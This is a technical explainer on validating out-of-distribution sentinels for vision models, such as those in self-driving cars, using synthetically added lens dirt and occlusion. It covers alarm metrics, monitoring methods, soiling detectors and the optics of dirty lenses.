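# Validating out-of-distribution sentinels with synthetic occlusion and dirty-camera images

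## What an out-of-distribution sentinel is and what a test of it must show

An out-of-distribution (OOD) sentinel is a program that runs beside a machine-learning vision model. It scores each incoming image on how different it looks from the model's training images, and raises an alarm when the score passes a set limit. Researchers propose sentinels for self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones because a neural network returns an answer for any image, good or bad. Papers also call them OOD detectors, runtime monitors or supervisors. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, list anomaly, novelty and outlier detection as other names for the same task. A common test uses software to add blur, dirt or a blocked region to clean photographs, then counts the alarms. How much this proves depends on what the tester compares the alarms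 with.

Mud on a car's front camera can hide a cyclist from the car's object detector, a network that draws a labelled box around each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in the frame. The detector still returns a list of boxes, but the list has none for the cyclist, and it doesn't reveal the omission because a street without a cyclist would produce the same list. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four kinds of detector error. A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, name the wrong class or get the size wrong. In the laboratory, a tester finds these errors by comparing the output with labels. There are no labels on the road, so any check has to rely on indirect signs, such as a second sensor disagreeing with the camera or an object vanishing between one frame and the next. An out-of-distribution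 sentinel uses a different sign, which is how strange the image looks. Mud does make a frame look strange, but that doesn't establish whether the boxes are wrong.

### Score, threshold and alarm

The monitored model f is right on an image x when f(x) = Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the correct answer. The sentinel computes a score s(x), higher for stranger images, and raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. In a simple example from Cheng and colleagues, the sentinel takes a classifier's highest class probability, rescaled to reduce overconfidence, and reports the image as out-of-distribution if that probability is below 0.6. Here s(x) is one minus the probability and τ is 0.4. Lowering τ stops more bad images but also more good ones. After an alarm the machine needs a fallback, and Rahman and colleagues mention a fail-safe mode, a less capable but safe system, and a human operator.

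An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Nobody can write that distribution down for street photographs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers conventionally treat the dataset's held-out test images as in-distribution and build a second set of images to represent out-of-distribution inputs.

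That second set can depart from the training data in its appearance or in its content. Under covariate shift the image looks different but the correct answer stays the same. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, trace it to failing sensors and to changes in outside conditions such as snow, fog or nightfall. Soiling belongs here: the mud alters the picture, and the cyclist is still in the road. Under semantic shift the scene itself holds something new, as when a dog walks in front of a detector that has no class for dogs. (Usage varies. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for odd members of known classes, such as an overturned truck.)

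A model cannot correctly classify an object whose class is not among its labels, so every alarm the sentinel raises on such an object also flags an error. With a dirty lens, the model may still be right, so the tester has to check whether each prediction was correct.

### Four outcomes, two rates and AUROC

At a given threshold, every image falls into one of four cells.

| | Model wrong | Model right |
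|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True positive (safety gain) | False positive (availability cost) |
| **No alarm** | False negative (residual hazard) | True negative |

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the measures named in brackets to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Each measure is a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that the model gets wrong and the sentinel rejects, residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the sentinel accepts, and availability cost is the share that the model gets right but the sentinel rejects.

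Before filling in the table, the tester must decide when an object detector counts as wrong on a whole image. Dario and colleagues use a strict rule: a single missed or spurious box makes the whole image count as wrong. A box matches the true one only if their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.7, whereas most applications use 0.5. The rule suits their main test set, in which each image contains exactly one runway. In a street scene with twenty objects, it would treat missing a parked car on the horizon the same as missing a cyclist in front of the bumper.

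Two rates summarise the table. The true-positive rate is the share of wrong images that set off an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of right images that do. Six invented frames show how they work.

| Frame | Lens | Score s(x) | Alarm at τ = 0.5 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | muddy | 0.9 | yes | right |
| 2 | muddy | 0.8 | yes | wrong |
| 3 | muddy | 0.7 | yes | right |
| 4 | clean | 0.4 | no | right |
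| 5 | clean | 0.3 | no | wrong |
| 6 | clean | 0.2 | no | right |

The model is wrong on frames 2 and 5, and only frame 2 sets off an alarm, so the true-positive rate is 1/2. Two of the four frames the model gets right also set off an alarm, so the false-positive rate is 1/2 as well. The sentinel therefore does no better than chance at detecting the model's errors. If the tester instead counts muddy frames as positives, the same frames, scores and threshold give a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0, because all three muddy frames set off an alarm and no clean frame does. Papers report both kinds of figure under the same names, so readers should check what counted as a positive.

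Both rates depend on τ, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every value of τ, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. In the example, pairing each wrong frame with each right frame gives 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. Frame 2 scores higher than frames 3, 4 and 6, and frame 5 scores higher than only frame 6. The wrong frame therefore scores higher in 4 of the 8 pairs, and AUROC is 0.5. Pairing muddy frames with clean ones gives 9 pairs, the muddy frame scores higher in all of them, and AUROC is 1. AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but a car runs with one threshold, which can be badly chosen even when AUROC is good.

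### Three targets for a monitor

The six frames were rigged to make a point about what a monitor is looking for. Dario and colleagues separate three possible targets.

A monitor can detect operation outside the specified conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. For the runway detector, these conditions include a cone of permitted positions and angles behind the runway, a fully visible runway with its markings, and clear daylight without fog or rain. Even in the ordinary training data, only 7,868 of the 12,212 images, about 64%, lay inside the cone. The monitor in this experiment compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted ranges and does not examine the image. This makes it simple to verify, but it cannot detect conditions that affect only the image. When the experimenters added fog, which violates the specification, the position and attitude did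 not change and the monitor had no weather data. It would miss mud on the lens for the same reason.

Or a monitor can watch for inputs unlike the training data, which is the out-of-distribution question proper.

The remaining target is the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of all x for which its output f(x) equals the correct output Ω(x), and they call all other inputs out-of-model-scope (OMS). A perfect OMS monitor raises an alarm on exactly those other inputs. It is specific to one network, because a retrained f makes different mistakes. A perfect OOD detector depends only on the task and the training data, so a tester can grade one without running f. This is convenient, but a good result on such a test doesn't show whether the detector catches the model's errors.

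Two pictures from their paper show that detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is different from detecting a network's errors. Both come from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet-34, a common network design, classifies them. The first shows a cat and has been brightened by a factor of four. Brightening the test images this much lowers the network's accuracy from 93.7% to 37.9%, so the picture can reasonably be called OOD, but the network still labels it correctly. An OOD detector that works as intended raises an alarm and rejects a correct answer. The second is an unaltered picture of a frog from the ordinary test set, which the network misclassifies. The same detector raises no alarm, so the error goes through, and making it better at detecting OOD inputs would fix neither case.

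The brightness series also shows that the distribution has no sharp border. At a factor of two, the network still classifies 80.4% of the images correctly. Someone has to decide whether images at that setting count as out-of-distribution, and the sentinel's score depends on that decision. Checking whether the network labelled an image correctly doesn't require this judgment.

Dario and colleagues use "OOD monitor" only for components that read just the input and its metadata, and they call anything that reads the model's internal values or outputs an OMS monitor. Guérin and colleagues instead use OOD and OMS to describe two ways of evaluating a monitor, whatever it reads. The second usage is more helpful for testing because it lets a tester evaluate the same sentinel in both ways.

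### Why testers add the dirt by program

Photographs taken through dirty lenses would be the natural test material, but they are hard to gather. Mud lands on lenses unpredictably, operators wipe it off, and somebody would have to label objects that the dirt partly hides. Ferreira and colleagues note more generally that training data tend to underrepresent rare conditions.

Programmed corruption avoids this problem. The tester alters the pixels of a clean, labelled image, and the labels still apply to the altered copy. Both versions show the same scene, so any change in the detector's output must come from the corruption. The tester also sets the severity, so it is known. Dario and colleagues applied five corruptions (brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and Gaussian noise) at three severities to 2,212 labelled images, producing 33,180 test images with no new labelling. They did not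 include lens dirt, but the procedure for it would be the same. According to Guérin and colleagues, most studies of covariate shift detection use test sets built by similar alterations.

The original labels do not always fit the altered images. The same paper questions whether a heavily brightened image of a dog should still be labeled a dog. The problem is sharper with mud, because a patch can cover a cyclist completely, and the label then records a cyclist whom no detector could find in that frame. Dropping the label would be fair when comparing detectors, but a safety test should keep it, because the cyclist is still in the road and an alarm is most useful in such a frame.

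### What a test can claim

A test on corrupted images can support three claims, and each takes more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the sentinel detects the corruption, meaning that it scores muddy copies higher than clean originals. The tester can show this with the two sets of images and their scores, without the monitored model or any object labels.

A stronger claim is that the sentinel raises alarms on the images the model gets wrong. To test this, the tester must run the model f on every image, including the clean ones, compare its answers with the labels, and fill in all four cells of the outcome table. Guérin and colleagues argue that detecting the model's errors is the real purpose of a monitor, and their experiments show that a monitor can separate clean from altered images perfectly and still miss many of those errors.

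The strongest claim is that acting on the alarms makes the whole system safer. This depends on the fallback and on timing. Cheng and colleagues describe a driving system that processes ten frames a second and loses sight of an object. The car keeps moving until the monitor reacts, and if that takes too long, even full braking will not prevent a collision. Evidence that the system is safer has to come from the machine's behaviour. Rahman and colleagues report such evidence for a robot that switched to a safe recovery behaviour when a camera image looked too unfamiliar. It had fewer collisions than the baseline and finished faster.

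When Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone, it added a "degradation detection system", which serves as a sentinel on public roads. It is supposed to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine incidents involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving driver-assistance system. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detection system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA presents these failures as concerns rather than final findings. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. The report mentions glare and airborne matter such as dust, but not mud on the lens. NHTSA has moved the case to an engineering analysis, which covers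 an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition until the system alerts the driver, and from the alert until the system disengages. A test on single corrupted images does not measure these intervals.

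## How sentinels compute an alarm

Any warning to the driver starts with the score s(x) for a single frame. Methods differ mainly in whether they compute the score from the image itself, values inside a neural network, or the network's final output. Developers instead train soiling detectors on labelled images of dirty lenses, so these detectors respond to dirt rather than to unusual images in general. Mud in one corner of the lens is harder to detect than mud all over it, and the methods miss it for different reasons.

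### Measuring the picture itself

The simplest sentinels need no neural network. Dario and colleagues built one for their runway detector by adapting a method from Torens and colleagues. It computes four numbers for each image: brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), entropy (how evenly the pixels spread over the possible values) and edge amount (how much sharp detail the image contains). Before deployment, the developers compute these numbers for every training image and fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) to each of the four. They set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example at the 1% quantile. At runtime, the sentinel raises an alarm if any of the four numbers falls outside its limits.

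A single property outside its limits sets off the alarm, so if each pair of limits excludes 2% of ordinary images, the four pairs together can cause false alarms on up to 8%. The method checks each property separately, so it passes an image whose brightness and edge amount are each normal but never occur together in the training data.

All four numbers describe the whole frame. Fog or sensor noise alters nearly every pixel and so moves them a long way, but a small patch of mud does not. A monitor for surveillance cameras shows how much dirt such a rule needs. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, compare each frame with recent clean frames from the same camera instead of with a training set. They measure the average brightness μ, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the average difference g between neighbouring pixels, which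 falls when something hides the texture of the scene. The reference values μ* and g* are averages over the last 12 clean frames. In their main tests, the monitor suspects a covered lens only when three conditions hold together:

- g < 0.45 g*
- 20 < |μ − μ*| ≤ 45
- 60 ≤ μ ≤ 120

A further check on a coarse 32 × 32 grid rules out changes in lighting. Frames that set off an alarm never enter the reference, so a cover cannot become part of it, even if it stays in place for an hour.

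If flat, opaque mud covers a share p of an evenly textured frame, the covered part has no texture, so g drops to about (1 − p)g*. The first condition therefore holds only if the mud covers more than 55% of the frame. A patch over 2% of the frame lowers g by 2%. If that patch is 90 levels darker than the scene behind it, average brightness falls by 1.8 levels, but the rule requires a change of more than 20. Ma and colleagues exclude subtle partial covers from the monitor's declared scope. On public test video, the monitor caught 66.7% of covers within that scope and 1.6% of those outside it.

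An autoencoder replaces these hand-picked measurements with learned ones. It is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the picture from the code. Developers train it on ordinary images only, expecting it to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. A typical score is the mean squared difference between the original pixels xᵢ and the rebuilt pixels x̂ᵢ:

s(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

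Here n is the number of pixels, so a small patch again contributes only a small share of the score. A plain brown patch of mud may also be easier to rebuild than the leaves it covers, which could lower the error. Ferreira and colleagues describe a variant that fits an outlier detector to the codes rather than using the rebuilt pictures. They also warn that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so the autoencoder can handle an image well even when the monitored model fails on it.

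### Distances and densities in feature space

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called features. Early layers mostly capture fine detail, and later ones reflect more of how the network interprets the image. Let z be the features that a chosen layer produces for image x. A feature-based sentinel stores or summarises the z values of the training images and measures how far a new image's z lies from them.

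Lee and colleagues proposed a widely used version in 2018, based on the Mahalanobis distance. Developers compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The distance to the closest class is the score:

s(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images hardly vary. With a single feature, a deviation of 3 gives a score of 9 if the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.09 if it is 10. The formula assumes that the features of each class form one roughly elliptical cloud. Nearest-neighbour methods do not make this assumption. They keep the training features and use the distance from z to the k-th closest one as the score. These methods do not need to fit a distribution, but the vehicle has to store the features and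 search them for every frame.

Box abstraction takes less computation. In the version that Dario and colleagues use, developers collect the logits of every object that the detector found in the training images. Logits are the raw numbers in the network's last layer, before it converts them into probabilities. The developers discard the wrong detections, group the remaining logit vectors by similarity, and store the lowest and highest value of each coordinate in each group. Each group's set of ranges is a "box", unrelated to the rectangles that the detector draws on the picture. A new detection passes if its logits fit inside at least one box. The check takes only a few comparisons, but a box can include combinations of values that no training example had.

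These methods usually take z from the monitored model. More recent work takes it from a vision foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images for general use. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to compute one feature vector per image, then estimates how common similar vectors are in the training data. It compares several ways of doing this.

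| Method | Fitted in advance | Familiarity score c(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean feature similarity | The mean training vector z̄ | Cosine of the angle between z and z̄ |
| One-class support vector machine | A boundary (w, ρ) with most training vectors on one side | w · φ(z) − ρ |
| Gaussian mixture | K bell-shaped clusters with weights π_k, means μ_k and covariances Σ_k | log Σ_k π_k N(z; μ_k, Σ_k) |
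| Normalizing flow | An invertible network g that maps training vectors onto a standard normal distribution | log N(g(z); 0, I) + log D(z) |

Each c(x) is higher for familiar images, so the sentinel's score is s(x) = −c(x). In the table, φ maps the features into a space where a flat boundary can separate them, and N is the density of a normal distribution. The distribution of real feature vectors has no convenient formula, so the flow uses a network g to map each vector to a point whose density can be calculated with the normal distribution. D(z), the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of g, corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around z.

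The strongest combination in their tests was a flow on features from Grounding DINO, a foundation model for finding objects. It separated clean images from images with synthetic raindrops on the lens almost perfectly, but did worse on real rain that left no drops on the lens. The method needs no access to the monitored model, which helps when a supplier keeps that model secret.

### Eight muddy patches out of 400

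Whether a sentinel can detect a small spot of dirt depends on how it combines information from different parts of the frame. Suppose a network computes features for each of 400 image patches, and mud covers 8 of them, changing the features of each covered patch by Δ. If the sentinel averages the features over all patches before scoring, the average changes by 8/400 × Δ = 0.02Δ.

The Mahalanobis score shrinks further because it squares the deviation. For a frame whose average would otherwise equal the training mean, the score is 0.02² = 0.0004 times what it would be if mud covered every patch. Clean frames differ from each other too, since a tunnel and an open motorway have different averages, and so small a shift can easily disappear among those differences. (The 2% is exact only if the mud leaves the other 392 patches' features unchanged. Many networks mix information between neighbouring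 patches, so the real shift can be larger or smaller.)

The alternative is to score each patch separately and combine the scores afterwards. Suppose every clean patch scores 0.2 and every covered one 0.9.

| Rule for combining patch scores | Clean frame | Frame with 8 covered patches |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 400 | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Mean of the 20 highest | 0.200 | 0.480 |
| Highest score | 0.200 | 0.900 |

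The maximum keeps the whole signal, and a top-k score, here the mean of the 20 highest, keeps a good part of it. But real clean patches don't all score 0.2, and the maximum depends only on the highest score. If each clean patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold and the patches are independent, a clean frame of 400 patches sets off an alarm with probability 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. To reduce this to 1%, the developer would have to raise the threshold until only about 1 clean patch in 40,000 exceeded it, and the sentinel might then miss thin mud.

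Requiring at least three patches above the original threshold lowers the false alarm rate to about 0.8% and still catches the eight muddy patches. That rate depends heavily on patches crossing the threshold independently, but an unusual building fills many neighbouring patches at once, so it can also trigger the alarm.

Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, measured a similar trade-off in simulated driving scenes. Their anomalies were things like a stop sign on a billboard or a robot on the road, not dirt. The foundation model DINOv2 gave them features for 256 patches per image, and they compared these with patches from scenes that the vehicle was known to handle safely. The score of patch j is

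s_j = −max over stored patches z′ of cos(z_j, z′)

so a patch scores high when even its best match is poor. The image-level formula in their paper also takes the maximum over the patches of the new frame. Read literally, it makes the best-matching patch decide the result, and one clean patch would be enough to make a muddy frame look normal. A sentinel for dirt needs the worst-matching patch, or a map of all the patch scores like the one they use to locate anomalies.

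Ronecker and colleagues found that scoring patch by patch raised false alarms on 49% of normal frames. Averaging the features within each object before scoring lowered this to 27%. It also lowered detection of unfamiliar objects such as the robot from 57% to 31%, although the two versions detected about equally many anomalies over the whole dataset. Many false alarms came from patches of vegetation and unusual buildings. When the researchers deleted small isolated groups of high-scoring patches, the patch-based version's false alarms dropped to 36% with no loss of detection. The same filter could be a poor choice for detecting dirt on a camera lens, because a fleck of mud would also appear as a small isolated group.

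### Confidence, energy and disagreement

Some sentinels look only at the model's answer. The usual baseline, which Hendrycks and Gimpel published in 2017, is the score from the 0.6 example: one minus the highest class probability. A classifier produces a logit ℓ_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Only the threshold has to be fitted, and the calculation takes almost no compute. Its weakness is that the probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the image shows. If every logit falls by the same amount, the probabilities don't change.

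The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the information that softmax discards:

s(x) = −log Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

If dirt lowers an image's logits from 10, 2 and 1 to 4, −4 and −5, the highest probability stays at 0.9995, so the softmax sentinel gives the clean and dirty images the same score. The energy score rises from about −10 to about −4, but it helps only if dirt does lower the logits. In experiments by Keser and colleagues, the energy score did no better than chance at separating images with raindrops on the lens from clean ones.

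ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, divides the logits by a constant called the temperature and slightly alters the input image to push the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images further apart. Ferreira and colleagues report that such output-based methods have done well at recognising shifted inputs but seem to do worse at detecting the model's actual errors. They also note that most of these methods suit classifiers, which give one answer per image. An object detector gives one answer per object, so mud over a cyclist may not lower its confidence in a lorry across the road.

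Another approach is to train several networks for the same task and see whether they agree. A common score for an ensemble of M networks is

s(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

where p_m is the probability vector from network m, p̄ is the average of these vectors, and H is entropy, which measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. Suppose one network gives "cyclist" 90% and another gives it 10%. Their average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each network alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The score is 0.53 bits. If both networks give 50%, the score is 0, because they agree that the picture is ambiguous.

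Running M networks takes roughly M times the computation. Monte Carlo dropout avoids training several networks. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. This method leaves dropout on in operation, runs one network repeatedly and measures how much the outputs vary. Ferreira and colleagues find that approximate methods like this are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems, depending on how much they simplify. An ensemble can help with a half-covered cyclist, because some networks recognise the cyclist and others don't, but when mud on the camera hides the cyclist completely, all the outputs are likely to agree that the road is empty.

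### Missed objects and shared features

A sentinel that uses only the model's detections gets no information about an object the model misses. Suppose it scores each detected object b and takes the highest score, s(x) = max over b of s(b). A missed cyclist adds no term to this maximum. If the street is otherwise empty, the list of detections is empty and the maximum is undefined, so a programmer has to choose what the sentinel returns. Raising an alarm on every empty list would suit Dario and colleagues' images, which each contain one runway, but on the road it would trigger an alarm on every empty street.

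Partial dirt can have the same effect. Dario and colleagues' detector reports only detections with a confidence above 0.695. If dirt reduces the confidence for a runway from 0.9 to 0.6, the runway disappears from the list, even though the network responded to it. A sentinel could also use the rejected candidates, but many of them don't match a real object. Other monitors use evidence from outside the current list. In 2019, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub built a false-negative detector that raises an alarm when a traffic sign detector has probably missed a sign.

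A sentinel that shares the model's features, z, has another blind spot. If a clean and a muddy image produce the same z, any score that depends only on z is the same for both. Once a corruption has erased a detail in the early layers, neither the model nor the sentinel can recover it from later layers. The features may also change but stay in a region that the training images occupy, for example if the features of a muddy street are close to those of a plain stretch of road.

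Dario and colleagues' box-abstraction monitor, which checks the detector's own logits, became much less useful on corrupted images. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor's alarms caught errors on only 4.7% of all images. They attribute this to the monitor's close ties to the model. Missed runways may also contribute, because the monitor has no logits to check when the detector finds nothing. The published totals don't separate the two causes.

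Shared features don't always make a sentinel fail. Keser and colleagues applied several methods to one segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a street scene. A nearest-neighbour score on the network's features did no better than chance at recognising raindrops on the lens, but GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, recognised them almost perfectly. The network therefore still contained information about the raindrops that the nearest-neighbour score missed.

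A separate foundation model does not depend on the monitored model's features, but it still sees through the same dirty lens. It also has no information about which changes the monitored model can tolerate. Ferreira and colleagues point out that, in input monitoring generally, independence makes a monitor easier to develop but makes a particular model's errors harder to predict.

### Detectors trained to find dirt

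Engineers can train a network to recognise dirt instead of treating it as one more unfamiliar input. In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) defined this task for the cameras around a car. They collected 76,448 images, and annotators roughly outlined the dirt by hand. A region counted as opaque if nobody could tell what was behind it, and as transparent if the view was blurred or distorted but the colours of the scene still came through. An image could contain either kind, both or neither.

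SoilingNet shares its encoder, the part of a network that computes features, with the car's object detector and segmentation network. A small decoder with two convolution layers turns the features into a prediction for each 64 × 64-pixel tile. The network learns to match annotators' labels during training. Its main purpose is to switch on a washer that sprays the lens with warm water, so each false alarm wastes water from the tank.

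Early systems of this kind gave each tile the label of its most likely class. Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, show how this goes wrong. Suppose the network gives a tile 47% for clean, 35% for opaque, 13% for semi-transparent and 5% for transparent. The tile counts as clean, although the three kinds of dirt together make up 53%. Their network instead predicts coverage, the share of each tile's pixels that belongs to each class:

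coverage of class c in a tile = pixels of class c in the tile / all pixels in the tile

The four shares in a tile add up to 1. Training reduces the root mean square error between the true and predicted shares, so the network doesn't need to trace the exact edge of the dirt.

Coverage also registers small areas of dirt. In their classification experiment, Das and colleagues divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid. Each of the 16 tiles would hold 25 of the 400 patches in the example above. If all eight muddy patches lie in one tile, dirt covers 32% of that tile but only 2% of the frame. Labelling the tile with its most likely class could still miss the dirt, because the other 68% of the tile is clean, but a coverage value of 0.32 would record it.

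Later detectors label every pixel. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022), a thesis, does this for mud, dirt, water and foam, and notes that drying mud stays in place from frame to frame while water and foam move. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) compared nine segmentation networks. The best reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet. Beránek and colleagues caution that the results are not directly comparable, because they had only the 5,000 images that Valeo, a supplier to carmakers, had published. The units also differ. Beránek and colleagues describe TiledSoilingNet's tiles as 4 × 4 pixels, but Das and colleagues describe a grid of 4 × 4 tiles per image. Das and colleagues' results cover only about 187,000 tiles, and three images of SoilingNet's size would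 supply that many if each tile were 4 × 4 pixels.

Labels give these detectors two advantages over general OOD sentinels on the kinds of dirt they were trained on. The detectors can locate the dirt, so a car can wash the right camera or rely less on the affected part of the image. They can also learn to ignore unusual scenes seen through a clean lens. Sharing an encoder with the object detector barely reduced SoilingNet's detection rate, which was 55% with the shared encoder and 56% with its own, at the same false alarm rate. Its decoder had learned from labelled examples how dirt alters the shared features. An OOD sentinel trained only on clean images cannot learn this.

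The detector is limited by the examples in its training set. Cracked glass or a sticker may look unlike anything in that set, and the detector has no "unknown" output. TiledSoilingNet has to divide the whole tile among clean, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque. It might still classify a sticker as opaque, because the classes describe how much a person can see through the dirt rather than what the dirt is made of, but success on mud doesn't guarantee that it will.

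SoilingNet had trouble with even smaller changes. Uřičář and colleagues trained it only on front and rear cameras, and its accuracy fell when they added the side cameras to the test. It also tended to classify motion blur as transparent soiling. Das and colleagues found that TiledSoilingNet confused clouds and sun glare with opaque dirt. More varied training images can help reduce such errors. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) credits DirtyGAN, a network that generates artificial dirt for training, with an 18% improvement in detection accuracy. These images widen the range of dirt covered in training, but the detector's output is still a guess for anything outside that range.

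According to its documentation, NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* runs both kinds of check. It first records a baseline of image-quality measurements for each camera, then scores every frame against it. It reports a camera as invalid if it detects either out-of-distribution images or a blockage. Blockage includes physical obstruction, fogging and complete coverage of the lens. The software reports the camera as valid again when image quality returns to the baseline range.

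## How synthetic occlusion and lens dirt are generated

A program that adds dirt to a clean image has to compute a new value for every pixel, and that value depends largely on the camera's optics.

### What dirt on the glass does to the light

A car's camera focuses on things metres away, so mud on its front glass is too close to be in focus. Light from one point in the street spreads across the whole lens opening before the lens focuses it onto a pixel. A speck of mud blocks only part of that light, so the pixel darkens without going black. The speck blocks some of the light headed for neighbouring pixels too, so it appears as a soft smudge. It also scatters some light from the sun or sky into the camera, which brightens the same pixels.

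Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, combined both effects in one equation. In simplified notation it is

I′(x, y) = a(x, y) · I(x, y) + b(x, y)

I is the clean image and I′ the dirty one. The attenuation a is the share of the scene's light that still gets through, from 1 for clean glass to 0 for a complete block, and b is the scattered light. Both vary over the image, but smoothly, because the lens blurs the dirt. In the fuller version,

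a = t ∗ k and b = c · (f(t) ∗ k)

where t is the transmission of the dirt itself, k is the blur and ∗ means averaging each value with its surroundings. The function f gives the scattering for a given transmission, and c is the total light falling on the lens. Transmission falls exponentially with thickness, so if one layer of dust lets through half the light, two layers let through a quarter.

With dirt of a = 0.4 and b = 50, two neighbouring pixels with values 120 and 140 become 0.4 × 120 + 50 = 98 and 0.4 × 140 + 50 = 106. The difference between them shrinks from 20 to 8, because a scales both values and b adds the same amount to each. Edges in the scene get fainter but remain as long as a is above zero. Where a is zero, the image holds no information about what lies behind the dirt. Gu and colleagues rarely encountered this with dust and fingerprints, but Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019)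 note in *Let's Get Dirty* that mud can block a car's camera completely.

To check the equation, Gu and colleagues projected shifted checkerboards onto a scene and photographed it through a dirty lens. The black squares send out no light, so any brightness there is scatter, and the difference between white and black gives the attenuation. A checkerboard lights half the scene, so it should cause half as much scatter as lighting the whole scene. Adding each pixel's highest and lowest brightness across the pictures should therefore reproduce a photograph of the fully lit scene, and it did, with a mean error of 0.6%. In a second experiment, sixteen photographs of a striped sheet of paper were enough to map a and b for a lens smeared with house dust and fingerprints.

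They wanted the maps in order to remove dirt from photographs. The same equation can also add dirt, and they used it once to make a synthetic image for checking their removal method. A tester could map a few dirty lenses in the same way and apply the maps to any clean dataset. The tester would also have to account for lighting, because the amount of light the dirt scatters varies between scenes. For two photographs taken through the same dirty lens, the estimates of c in both the red and green channels were about 1.4 for one and 5.4 for the other, roughly a fourfold difference in scattered light. A generator that adds an identical grey haze to every frame doesn't reproduce this variation. The equation also fails when the sun shines straight into the lens and causes flare, and it needs an extra term when some of the dirt lies over bright sky and some over deep shadow.

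Applying the equation to finished photographs introduces two more errors. First, the equation describes light, but stored pixel values aren't proportional to light. With a typical tone curve (an exponent of 1/2.2), halving the light takes a pixel from 120 to about 88, whereas halving the stored value gives 60. Second, a real camera adds sensor noise after the light has passed the dirt. Multiplying a finished photograph by 0.4 also shrinks the noise to 40%, so synthetic dirt looks smoother than real dirt.

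### Rectangles, soft spots and vans

The simplest generator picks a rectangle with random width, height and position, then sets every pixel inside it to one colour. In the equation, a is 0 and b is the chosen colour inside the rectangle, while a is 1 and b is 0 outside it. The tester knows the exact coverage, which is the rectangle's area divided by the frame's. But the rectangle has sharp edges and corners, which out-of-focus dirt cannot have, and a sentinel may react to those.

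Papers also use "occlusion" for one object in the scene hiding another, such as a van in front of a cyclist. The van is in focus, has a sharp outline and has its own label. It shifts against the background as the car moves, whereas mud on the lens stays at the same place in the frame. Objects often hide one another in ordinary street photographs, so this kind of occlusion is usually in-distribution, and a sentinel that does not flag it has not necessarily failed. A fence close to the camera is an intermediate case, because the same equation describes it and dirt, but its blur depends on its distance from the camera.

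Soft spots look more like dust. *Dirty Glass*, a 2007 computer graphics paper by Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues, treated contamination on glass as a thin scattering layer, but most test generators use simpler models. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) models each dust grain as a two-dimensional bell curve that darkens the image most at its centre. The program randomises the curve's height and its covariance matrix, which sets its width, stretch and tilt. It then cuts off the corners of the square it drew the grain on, so that the grain blends into the picture. The researchers chose the number of grains by trial and error, so that the darkening was noticeable.

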